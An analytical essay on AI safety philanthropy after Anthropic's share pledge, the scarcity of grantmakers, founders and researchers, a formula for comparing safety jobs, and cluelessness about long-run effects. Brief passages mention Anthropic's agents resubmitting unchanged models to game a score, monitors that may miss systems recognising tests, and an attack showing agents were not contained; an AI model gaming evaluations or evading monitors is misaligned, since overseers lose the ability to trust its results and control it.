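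Anthropic has set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund. TechCrunch estimates that this fund is worth about $80 billion, staff pledges $23 billion and the company's matching donations $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

Most of this money will not go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this estimate covers all causes and assumes that OpenAI also goes public, which may not happen until 2027 or later.

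One person who follows AI safety funding closely has guessed that about 17 per cent of the founders' wealth will go to good AI safety work, but warned readers not to rely on the number. For a stake of $150 billion, that would be about $25 billion. Spread over ten years, it would raise annual giving from $1.8 billion to $4.3 billion. The marginal dollar would then do 42 per cent as much good as it does today under logarithmic returns, or 72 per cent as much with η = 0.375.

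The money will take time to arrive, if it arrives at all. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledges are apparently not legally binding. Share prices could also collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for a strategy meeting in October 2026, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on a 10 per cent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

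A crash would hurt several safety funders at once. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are both heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna would still have other money. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that they had about $21 billion left between his personal fortune and their foundation, and that their stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million. A general fall in technology shares would hurt them more.

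When FTX collapsed, people who had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations lost the money they were counting on. One forum commenter thinks there may have been hundreds of these people.

This uncertainty raises the value of money that doesn't depend on AI companies. Suppose total giving in 2028 is equally likely to be $1.8 billion or $5.4 billion. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar then is worth either as much as today or a third as much, an average of 67 per cent of its value today. If giving were certain to be $3.6 billion, the same average, a dollar would be worth 50 per cent. A donor who holds AI shares benefits less from this, because she has most to give when other donors do too. One person Chen consulted raised the possible objection that safety funding may be worth much less after a crash. If AI progress had stalled, the work would be less urgent.

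### Which input is scarce

Most claims about what the field lacks come from people who would benefit if others believed them. Charities tend to say they need money, and funders who are recruiting say they need grantmakers. These claims can still be true, but it helps to look for independent evidence.

The case that money is scarce is strongest for organisations that Coefficient Giving doesn't favour. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), who doesn't run one of these charities, describes advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024, and in 2025 many were growing beyond what the fund could support. The fund expects to give slightly less in 2026 than in 2025. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", though it says it does this to concentrate on its most important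 bets. More money would clearly be of some use, but the projects Coefficient Giving rejects are presumably worth less on average than the ones it funds.

The best evidence on grantmakers comes from Coefficient Giving, whose technical safety team tripled over about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and a grantmaker there reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Under logarithmic returns, a 3.5-fold rise should have cut the marginal value of a dollar to 29 per cent of its earlier level. Either good projects had been waiting for someone to assess them, or the opportunities improved over the year, or the team was too generous in judging its own grants. The first explanation fits reports from former staff, but nobody independent has checked the third.

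Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its impact. One grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants at the end of 2025. Someone who publicised this estimate to argue for more grantmakers was also setting up a service to advise donors.

The shortage may have eased since then because each grantmaker now moves more money. Coefficient Giving typically requires approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One $160 million grant takes far less staff time than 160 grants of $1 million, so the remaining shortage is probably worst for small, unfamiliar projects. Faster decisions could also lead to more mistakes, which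 would take a few years to show up.

Founders seem to be scarce too. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to start ambitious AI safety projects on problems it says "no one owns". Founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. An offer of this size is better evidence of scarcity than simply saying founders are needed, because Coefficient Giving has to pay if good ones apply. But Coefficient Giving would benefit from having more applicants to choose from even if it already had enough, so the number of strong applications it turns down will be more informative than the offer.

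The scarcity of senior researchers is harder to judge, because much of the demand is for people who already work on safety elsewhere. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay more to compete for top talent, and hopes that staff at AI companies will leave to start their own projects. If a researcher moves from a company's safety team to a non-profit, the field gains only the difference in value between her new work and her old work. If every employer raises salaries by 50 per cent and the same people do the same work, the field gains nothing from the extra spending.

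Recruiting from outside the field avoids this. The mathematics institute, founded by Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September. Even 30 would add about 5 per cent to the 2025 count of technical staff. But the mathematicians will need time to learn the field, and the senior researchers best able to teach them are already in demand.

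Political advocacy is short of money partly for legal reasons. American tax law allows ordinary charities (501(c)(3) organisations) to do only limited lobbying and bars them from supporting candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is severely limited in what it can give to one and can't fund political campaigns at all. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic has placed a similar restriction on its new fund, whose shares may not support political contributions or lobbying. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the field's large donors already cover most of the obvious projects, but some partisan groups and candidates still need small donors.

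Advocacy's share of staff is also small. In the headcount, organisations classed mainly as advocacy have 79 staff, about 7 per cent of the total, although policy researchers elsewhere do some advocacy too. Large donors do fund some political work, and Forbes India describes Tuna and Moskovitz's grants as extending to policy advocacy and even lobbying.

When a legal restriction keeps some donors from funding an area, the resulting neglect is a good sign for donors who aren't bound by it. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them. That estimate covers more than advocacy, however, and Coefficient Giving has some reason to make these projects look good because it wants other donors to join it.

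Anthropic's wealth may widen the gap between research and advocacy funding. Several forum commenters expect its founders and staff to favour technical research over campaigns to slow AI down, which would threaten the source of their money. Some of these commenters want such campaigns, so they have a stake too. Suppose research receives $1.7 billion a year and advocacy $100 million, and new donors add $2.5 billion, all of it to research. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra research dollar falls to 40 per cent of what it was, while the value of an extra advocacy dollar is unchanged. A donor who was previously indifferent between the two should then prefer advocacy, provided she is confident that the campaigns she funds would do more good than harm.

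## Comparing places to work on AI safety

A donor who can't decide between research and advocacy can split her money. Someone choosing a job has to put most of her working time into one of them, and what she achieves depends on how good she is at it and on who would do it otherwise. One formula estimates how much a year in a job lowers the risk of catastrophe:

output × personal fit × share that would not have happened anyway × risk reduction per researcher-year − expected harm

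Output is what a typical person in the job achieves in a year, measured in average researcher-years, so it is 1 for a typical safety researcher. Personal fit is how productive you would be compared with that typical person. If a job's output is 2, your fit is 1.5 and a third of your work would not have happened without you, you add one researcher-year (2 × 1.5 × 1/3). The risk reduction per researcher-year was about 1.5 in a million in the earlier example of a 10 per cent risk and 10,000 researcher-years of effort, so you would lower the risk by that much, minus any harm you do.

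You can rank jobs that do no harm without knowing how much risk a researcher-year removes, because that figure multiplies every job's estimate equally. Two people can agree on which job is better even if one thinks doubling the field's effort would remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk and the other thinks it would remove 1 per cent.

### Problem, role and fit in the 80,000 Hours guide

*Personal fit*, an older 80,000 Hours article, gives a shorter formula in which your total impact is the average impact of an option multiplied by your personal fit. The organisation's 2026 career guide still multiplies the two. The average impact depends on the problem and the role. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* sorts roles into five groups: earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), communicating ideas, research, government and policy, and building organisations.

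Because the factors multiply, one very weak factor can make the product small even when the others are strong. *Taking prioritisation within EA seriously*, an EA Forum essay, gives the example of someone who picks the most important cause and then joins a completely ineffective organisation.

80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends comparing options on immediate impact, personal fit, job satisfaction, career capital (skills, connections and credentials) and how much a person would learn about what suits them. It doesn't ask readers to calculate a total, and the weight of each factor depends on a person's career stage. People aged 18 to 24 mostly explore, those from 24 to 34 mostly build career capital, and older people mostly use it, though anyone with a short time horizon should start using it sooner.

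The guide puts the most emphasis on which problem you work on. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* argues that choosing the right one could increase your impact more than a hundredfold, based on two comparisons that each give a factor of about 100.

One comparison is between social problems in rich countries and global health. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than poor people in rich countries, so resources should go about 20 times as far, and picking the best health programmes could add a factor of five. As a check, 80,000 Hours notes that British and American agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell's charities can do it for $3,000. At the earlier figure of about $5,000, the ratio is still about 200. This comparison is fairly reliable because the costs on both sides are known.

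The other comparison, between global health and AI, is much less certain. AI risk receives less than 1 per cent as much investment as global health. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, extra work on AI risk would do about 100 times as much good. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is larger in scale but less tractable, and expects very large differences between problems to shrink on closer study. It keeps the factor of 100 as a compromise.

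The funding ratio has already changed. The guide puts spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion a year. At 1 per cent of global health spending, that implies $100 billion for global health. If AI safety now receives $1.8 billion, the same $100 billion is about 56 times as much, down from 100 times.

A note in the guide also gives a lower, direct estimate. Its author finds it plausible that 10,000 people could lower the risks from AI by 1 per cent, which he equates to saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. That is perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save by earning to give for global health, and he considers it a low estimate because it ignores future generations. But 80 million is 1 per cent of everyone alive, so he must mean that they would lower the risk by one percentage point. If the risk is 10 per cent and they remove 1 per cent of it, they save 800 lives each, only twice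 as many as by earning to give.

We can compare the guess with the doubling model. If the 10,000 people work for ten years each, they raise the field's total effort from 10,000 to 110,000 researcher-years, or about 3.5 doublings. To lower a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent, each doubling has to remove about 3 per cent of the remaining risk, which is more cautious than the 5 to 10 per cent in the earlier career estimates.

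A hundredfold gain is therefore believable for someone who would otherwise have worked on a typical social problem in a rich country. For someone already working on global health, the gain from moving to AI safety could range from twofold to well over a hundredfold, depending mostly on tractability and on how much she values future generations.

The claim is little help to someone who has already decided to work on existential risk. 80,000 Hours ranks three risks as nearly tied: loss of control of AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. It also says that a great opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem. The jobs it advertises are not necessarily the best ones. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* argues that the organisation's recommendations partly reflect which roles its staff have had time to vet.

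### How unequal output is, and how well anyone can predict it

According to 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, a study of leaders in many fields found that the top 10 per cent of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom half only about 15 per cent. Members of the top group therefore produced, on average, five times the overall average, and those in the bottom half 0.3 times. The bottom half had the same share in the data on Norwegian universities used in the earlier career estimate. Citations are even more unequal, with most papers having only one and the top 0.01 per cent having over 1,000.

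This kind of inequality could make fit matter more than the choice of role. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in one job and in the top 30 per cent in another. If the top 30 per cent produce twice as much as average, the second job could be better for her even if a typical person does up to twice as much good in the first.

But she has to predict her performance before she takes the job. Some of the inequality is luck, since two equally good researchers can choose equally promising questions and one question can turn out to be much easier. And the methods employers use to predict performance are weak. 80,000 Hours takes its figures from a 2022 reanalysis of hiring research by Paul Sackett and colleagues:

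| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 |
| Match with personal interests | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

The older article gave 0.5 to 0.65 for the best methods, but according to the reanalysis, earlier work had overcorrected its data. These studies cover only the first few years in a job, so predictions about a whole career are probably less accurate. But they compare people who had already applied, and a test would probably distinguish better among people in general.

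Suppose that the logarithm of people's output follows a bell curve wide enough to roughly match the study of leaders, and that the correlation of 0.42 applies to this logarithm. The table shows the resulting average output, where 1 is the average for everyone.

| How we rank people | Top 10% | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| By what they actually produce (the study) | 5 | 0.3 |
| By a structured interview | 2.1 | 0.6 |
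| By an unstructured interview | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Someone who does extremely well in the best available test should therefore expect to produce about twice the average, even though the people who end up in the top tenth produce five times the average. Before someone has tried a job, an estimate of their fit much above 2 or below 0.6 is hard to justify. A strong record in very similar work could justify a higher estimate, but some of that success may be due to the team. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm.

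### Four jobs compared

Someone might be choosing between becoming an alignment researcher at a non-profit, a safety researcher at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models), a grantmaker or a policy advocate. The inputs below are invented, except for the grantmaker's total of $30 million a year, which comes from Muehlhauser's account of how much money a new hire would move.

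| | Non-profit researcher | Company researcher | Grantmaker | Policy advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in researcher-years | 1 | 3 | 100 | 4 |
| Personal fit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 60% | 40% | 4% | 60% |
| Researcher-years added | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Chance of harm × size of harm | 5% × 2 | 10% × 5 | 10% × 10 | 15% × 6 |
| Net researcher-years | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
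| Reduction in risk, in a million | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

We assume a 50 per cent chance that the non-profit would otherwise have hired someone 80 per cent as productive, so on average 40 per cent of the work would have happened anyway. Better models and more computing power triple the company researcher's output, but there is a 75 per cent chance that the company would otherwise have hired someone 80 per cent as productive. The advocate has a 1 per cent chance each year of bringing about a law worth 400 researcher-years.

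At $300,000 per researcher-year, the grantmaker's $30 million pays for 100 researcher-years, but most of them would have happened without her. We assume her grants are no better than the ones her employer would otherwise have made, but that if her post had been empty, the money would have been spent a year later and lost 10 per cent of its value. Filling the post therefore adds 10 researcher-years. There is also a 75 per cent chance that someone 80 per cent as good would have taken it, so her expected contribution is 4 researcher-years.

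We measure harm by the number of researcher-years it would take to undo it, and count only the harm you add by taking the job. For example, a grantmaker might fund work that speeds up AI, and an advocate might turn a political party against regulation.

Someone in an unrelated job who gives $150,000 a year to safety research pays for half a researcher-year, the same amount that the non-profit researcher adds. 80,000 Hours treats earning to give as a baseline that most of its readers can beat. Its example is a software engineer who earned $250,000 in 2012 and gave away half, almost enough to pay two non-profit chief executives $65,000 each. The same gift would pay for less than half a researcher-year of AI safety research at the price we assume.

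The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the net researcher-years for each job.

| Change | Non-profit researcher | Company researcher | Grantmaker | Policy advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| The funder would certainly have hired a grantmaker 90% as good | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| The company's post would have stayed empty | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
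| Your fit as a grantmaker is 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Your fit as an advocate is 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| The danger arrives within two years | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| The danger arrives in 15 years | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| The chance of harm doubles in every job | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

**Replaceability.** If another strong candidate were certain to take the post, the grantmaker would rank below the advocate. If the post would otherwise stay empty, as in Muehlhauser's account, the grantmaker's estimate would rise to 7.5. In the two rows on replaceability, we scale the harm along with the benefit, because anyone who would have done your work would also have done much of the same harm.

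**Fit.** A small difference in fit has a large effect on how much someone adds, because the other candidate's output stays the same. A grantmaker with a fit of 0.8 produces a fifth less than a typical one, but adds only half as much before we subtract harm and a third as much afterwards. An advocate with a fit of 1.5 makes more than twice the net contribution of a typical one and overtakes the grantmaker. Someone could reasonably expect either value before trying the job, so fit alone can determine which of the top two options is better.

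**Timelines.** If the danger arrives within two years, we assume that the company researcher's work counts double because it goes straight into the systems that matter. The non-profit researcher's work counts half as much because others need time to adopt it, the grantmaker's counts 40 per cent as much because many of her grants fund later work, and the advocate's counts a quarter as much because laws take time. The company researcher then ranks first. If the danger is 15 years away, we assume that the company researcher's work on current systems counts half as much and the other three people's work counts 25 to 50 per cent more, which puts the company researcher last.

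If the chance of harm doubles in every job, the grantmaker still ranks first, but the non-profit researcher moves ahead of the company researcher. The grantmaker's chance of harm would have to rise from 10 to 25 per cent for the grantmaker to fall level with the advocate.

Counting harm also makes the risk reduction per researcher-year matter again. If each doubling of effort removes 1 per cent of the risk rather than 10, a researcher-year reduces risk by about a tenth as much. Speeding up AI still does the same damage, so undoing it takes about ten times as many researcher-years. If all the harms in the table were of this kind, all four jobs would do more harm than good, and the non-profit job would do the least. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little should therefore be especially careful about side effects.

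The share of the grantmaker's money that counts is even less certain than any of these. If her grants do 1.5 times as much good as the minimum standard, as in an earlier example, filling the post is worth 60 researcher-years instead of 10, and her net contribution is 23 researcher-years. If only 30 per cent of the money would otherwise have been held for later, her net contribution is 0.2 researcher-years, the lowest of the four. Her contribution also depends on whether her grants bring new people into the field. If half of the researchers she pays would have done equally good safety work elsewhere, she adds 2 researcher-years before subtracting harm and 1 after, and ranks second to the advocate.

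### Working for a frontier AI company

The company job is also the one people disagree about most. The case for it is strongest in roles aimed directly at the risks, such as alignment research, information security and writing the rules for when a company may release a model. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that staff in these roles can do better work than outsiders because they have stronger models, more computing power and access to the people who will use their results. It adds that some of these roles are very hard to fill.

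A careful company may also influence others. Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks over the following year. Staff can also take what they learn to other organizations. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. It also reports that OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments. The page advertises career advice and doesn't say how often staff tried and failed.

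The main objection is that most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous AI. Even safety work can do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers people rate highly, made models easier to control but also more useful, and it has arguably sped up the whole field.

One person 80,000 Hours consulted thought a single researcher has a tiny effect on when AGI arrives. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that number by only 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work brings AGI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. The 1,100 people counted in the safety field would together lose 0.18 researcher-years.

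The real loss could be much larger because it comes just before AGI arrives, when the safety field might do ten times as much work a year as it does now. The loss would then be 1.8 researcher-years, which is more than a typical safety researcher achieves in a year. Someone who scales up models at a leading company also probably speeds up progress much more than the average conference author. So even a delay or speed-up of a few hours can matter, and capabilities work isn't harmless just because its effect on timelines is small.

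Some people think faster AI progress could reduce the risk. If computing power keeps growing while progress on AI models is slow, a later breakthrough could have sudden effects, because developers could immediately run the new systems on a huge scale. Progress by an unusually careful company could also keep less careful ones from taking the lead. The second argument depends on whether that company stays careful under commercial pressure, which is hard for a job applicant to judge.

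OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of highly capable AI, but the team reportedly didn't get it. Several senior staff left in spring 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Until a public outcry that May, the company also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay makes it hard to leave an AI company, that employees may come to share their colleagues' views of the risks, and that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied to work on safety.

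80,000 Hours thinks applicants have a weak argument when they say that doing harmful work doesn't matter because someone else would do it. A company presumably offers someone a job because she would do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she would do more harm. 80,000 Hours also sees a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen anyway. And someone who excuses the harm she does because the company could easily replace her has to discount the good she does for the same reason.

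80,000 Hours goes further and says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That seems too strong. In the comparison above, the researcher's contribution was either 0.7 or 1.75, depending on whether the company could have filled the post without them, and an employer often knows something about how easily it could fill a post.

80,000 Hours' overall verdict is "it's complicated". It advises against most business, product and capabilities roles unless you trust the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed. It is more positive about roles that target catastrophic risks, and guesses that securing powerful systems against theft is beneficial whether or not the company is responsible. In an EA Forum post introducing the updated article, Koehler (2024) wrote that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs.

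80,000 Hours has a possible conflict of interest. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as the article discloses. Most of the advice also dates from August 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face gave companies stronger reasons to pay for safety themselves. The case for working at an AI company is now strongest when the company wouldn't otherwise fund the work and the person doing it can afford to resign. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping savings and friends outside the company for this reason.

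### When the estimates overlap

If each estimate is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, a job that looks twice as good as another is actually worse about a third of the time. The estimates for the grantmaker and the advocate differ by a factor of two, so more arithmetic won't show which job is better, but trying the work might.

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the quickest tests: a few hours of reading, then a two-hour conversation with someone in the field, then about 20 hours of further conversations and books. It then recommends a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or course of two months to two years. *How to make career decisions and have impact* suggests doing work as close as possible to the real job and running experiments whose results you can't easily predict.

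Suppose someone's fit as an advocate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4. With the other inputs unchanged, she would add either −0.1 or 3.1 researcher-years a year, an average of 1.5. Another job would certainly add 1.5. A one-month trial that correctly identifies her fit 70 per cent of the time would raise her expected contribution to about 1.8 a year, because she would become an advocate only after a good result and otherwise take the other job. Over three years, she would gain about one researcher-year from the trial and lose about an eighth of one to the month's delay.

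If the other job added 3 researcher-years a year, the trial couldn't change her choice, since even after a good result she should expect to add only 2.1 as an advocate. The guide recommends testing until your best guess stops changing. Applying for several jobs is also a good test, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work. For an outside opinion, 80,000 Hours suggests averaging the predictions of at least five people.

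Someone who is still unsure can build skills that are useful in several scenarios. Security specialists, for instance, can work for a company, a government or a non-profit, and people who can run organisations have a similar choice. The guide gives the example of Megan Cansfield, who studied in China and became a social media analyst at the US embassy in Beijing. She later advised an American cybersecurity agency on working with other countries, and in 2025 won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The guide includes her story because it went well, but it shows how knowledge of China could be useful in several kinds of policy work.

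How long to spend on training depends on timelines. In the comparison, a non-profit researcher who takes a year off to raise her fit from 1 to 1.25 gives up 0.5 researcher-years and gains 0.25 in every later year. She breaks even after two more years of work, so the training is a bad choice if she expects the danger sooner. 80,000 Hours suggests reviewing a career plan every 6 to 24 months, which would let her adjust if her timelines change.

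Asking an employer who it would otherwise hire can be as useful as a trial, because the answer can change the estimate tenfold. The new researcher at the company in the comparison adds 1.75 researcher-years a year if the post would have stayed empty, but less than 0.2 if the company would certainly have hired someone 90 per cent as good.

Employers can't judge precisely how much worse their second choice is. If one candidate scores half a standard deviation higher than another on a test that predicts job performance as well as a structured interview does, the lower-scoring one would still do the job better about 43 per cent of the time. Employers also want their first choice to accept, so they may exaggerate how much they need her. It is more useful to ask what they did the last time their first choice declined, and whether they would now hire the runner-up, reopen the search or leave the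 post empty.

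## Where the method fails for long-run catastrophic risks

An applicant can find out who else would have taken a job and learn something about her fit from a month's trial, but she can't get the same kind of evidence that the work lowers the risk of catastrophe. The method also assumes that more effort helps, that survival has a known value and that people should act on very small probabilities. These assumptions are all open to doubt, but only some of the doubts matter when choosing between two safety jobs.

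### Nobody sees the catastrophe that didn't happen

Suppose a field's work has lowered a risk from 10 to 9 per cent. Humanity's chance of survival has then risen from 90 to 91 per cent, a relative increase of only about 1 per cent. Someone who gave the work a 50 per cent chance of having succeeded should raise that to just 50.3 per cent if humanity survives. Even if success meant removing the whole risk, the estimate should rise only to 52.6 per cent. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 per cent by the usual standards of a medical trial would take about 13,500 worlds with the work and as many without it.

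We also can't use survival to divide the credit among projects in the field, because they all took place in the same surviving world. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to learn from a failure.

Forecasters have no established track record of predicting long-run risks. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Studies of shorter forecasts consistently find that accuracy falls as people predict further ahead. In Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead but stayed above it.

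Engineers have a similar problem with nuclear reactors and don't wait for meltdowns to solve it. They measure how often pumps and valves fail, then work out how often enough of them would fail together. People who work on existential risks can also test parts of a defence. They can time how quickly a surveillance system detects a new virus, or count how often a monitor catches an AI agent that cheats. The effect of a project is then

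change in the measure × reduction in risk per unit of change

We can observe only the first factor. We can use it to rank two projects that improve the same measure, such as two methods of catching cheating agents, because the second factor is the same for both. But we can't use it alone to compare projects that improve different measures, such as a better monitor and a new law.

The second factor can also be far smaller than it looks. In the earlier example of three layers of defence, someone who tested each layer separately would miss the common cause that could disable all three, and so underestimate the chance of extinction by a factor of 11. People may also improve a measure without improving what it is meant to track, as when Anthropic's agents resubmitted unchanged models, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

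Intermediate measures are therefore more useful for identifying bad projects than for confirming good ones. A monitor that misses most staged attacks will probably miss real ones, but a monitor that catches every staged attack may still fail against a system that recognises when it is being tested. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face was good evidence that developers could not yet contain their agents, but a year without incidents would be much weaker evidence that they can.

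### When more effort might do harm

Comparing jobs involved subtracting each job's expected harm, which requires a probability that the work will backfire. Safety research might speed up AI development or lead companies to deploy risky systems sooner, and people disagree about how likely this is. Some philosophers think that no single probability is justified for many choices.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. The simple kind affects everything we do. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects don't fade with time. They don't cancel out either, because the sum of n independent gains and losses of equal size typically grows with the square root of n. In hindsight, helping her is about as likely to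 have made the world worse as better.

Greaves thinks this should not trouble anyone who is deciding what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We should assign the two stories equal probabilities, so they cancel out in the expected value.

Critics object that assigning equal probabilities can lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you might give it a one in two chance of being red, because it is either red or not red, or a one in ten chance, because red is one of ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted rule of assigning equal probabilities, and that medical statistics also relies on treating some possibilities as equally likely.

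In the complex kind of ignorance, there are reasons to expect one option to have systematically better long-run effects, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding of health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Much of AI safety involves this kind of ignorance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, argues that the distinction between the two kinds fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

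A project that will either lower a risk by 10 units or raise it by 10 has an expected value of 2 units if its chance of helping is 60 per cent. But someone might think the evidence fits any chance from 45 to 80 per cent equally well, and then the expected value is anywhere from −1 to 6 units.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers the maximality rule for such cases. Under this rule, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every set of probabilities you consider reasonable, so you have no preference between the project and doing nothing. Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between malaria nets, which save a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on an experience for a seriously ill child. He argues that once indirect effects count, a donor who only wants to do the most good need not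 prefer the nets.

When there are more than two options, the rule has the awkward consequence that it can permit one that is never the best choice. Suppose one reasonable set of probabilities gives options A, B and C values of 10, 0 and 4, and another gives them 0, 10 and 4. The rule permits C because neither A nor B beats it on both sets. Greaves also discusses a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no other does better on any set of probabilities. In this example, it would forbid all three.

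One reply is to settle on a best guess anyway, since people have to choose something. Mogensen calls this naive because a precise number implies that we know more than we do. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) argues instead that our probabilities in these cases are fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could change them a lot.

We can still calculate an expected value when it is fragile, but fragility makes further research more valuable. If the project above has a 60 per cent chance of helping, starting it now is worth 2 units. If its backers could first find out for certain whether it would help, they would start it only if it would, and the expected value would rise to 6 units. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4 units' worth of resources to find out. Doing research first seems the most useful response for a funder, who can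 pay for it before paying for the project.

It works less well for considerations that nobody has thought of, because even a range of probabilities covers only the possibilities someone has listed. Tarsney points out that the existential risks that most worry people now were mostly unimaginable 100 years ago. A donor in 1926 could not have asked how her gift would affect AI or engineered viruses, however carefully she estimated everything else. Some writers on cluelessness think Mogensen makes the problem look too easy by leaving out this unawareness.

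People know about some considerations that they can hardly assess. For example, if humanity died out, another civilisation might eventually settle this part of the universe. Someone who has no idea whether it would do better or worse than humanity may be unable to tell whether preventing extinction is good in the long run.

If we have no hint of which side unknown considerations favour, we can reasonably treat them like the old lady's dictator, as equally likely to favour either. But many of the considerations we have discovered so far, such as the effect of safety research on deployment, count against work that had looked clearly good. Anyone who expects more discoveries of this kind should lower their estimates in advance.

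A better reply is that a civilisation that survives can correct its mistakes, even if it takes 200 years to discover them. This favours projects that prevent irreversible outcomes and keep several options open. The sceptic can still doubt that later generations will use the time well, but this reply relies on a much weaker assumption than a forecast of the next million years.

### What survival is worth if the danger never ends

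Until now, a percentage point of survival has had a fixed value, because most comparisons were between ways of reducing the same risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, works out that value in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a model in which each century of human existence is worth v, humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century, and nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

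v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This is only four times the value of a century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 times if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. She raises the chance of surviving this century by f·r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

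f·r × v/r = f·v

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means more risk to remove but less future to save, and these two effects exactly offset each other. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing all of it is worth only one century.

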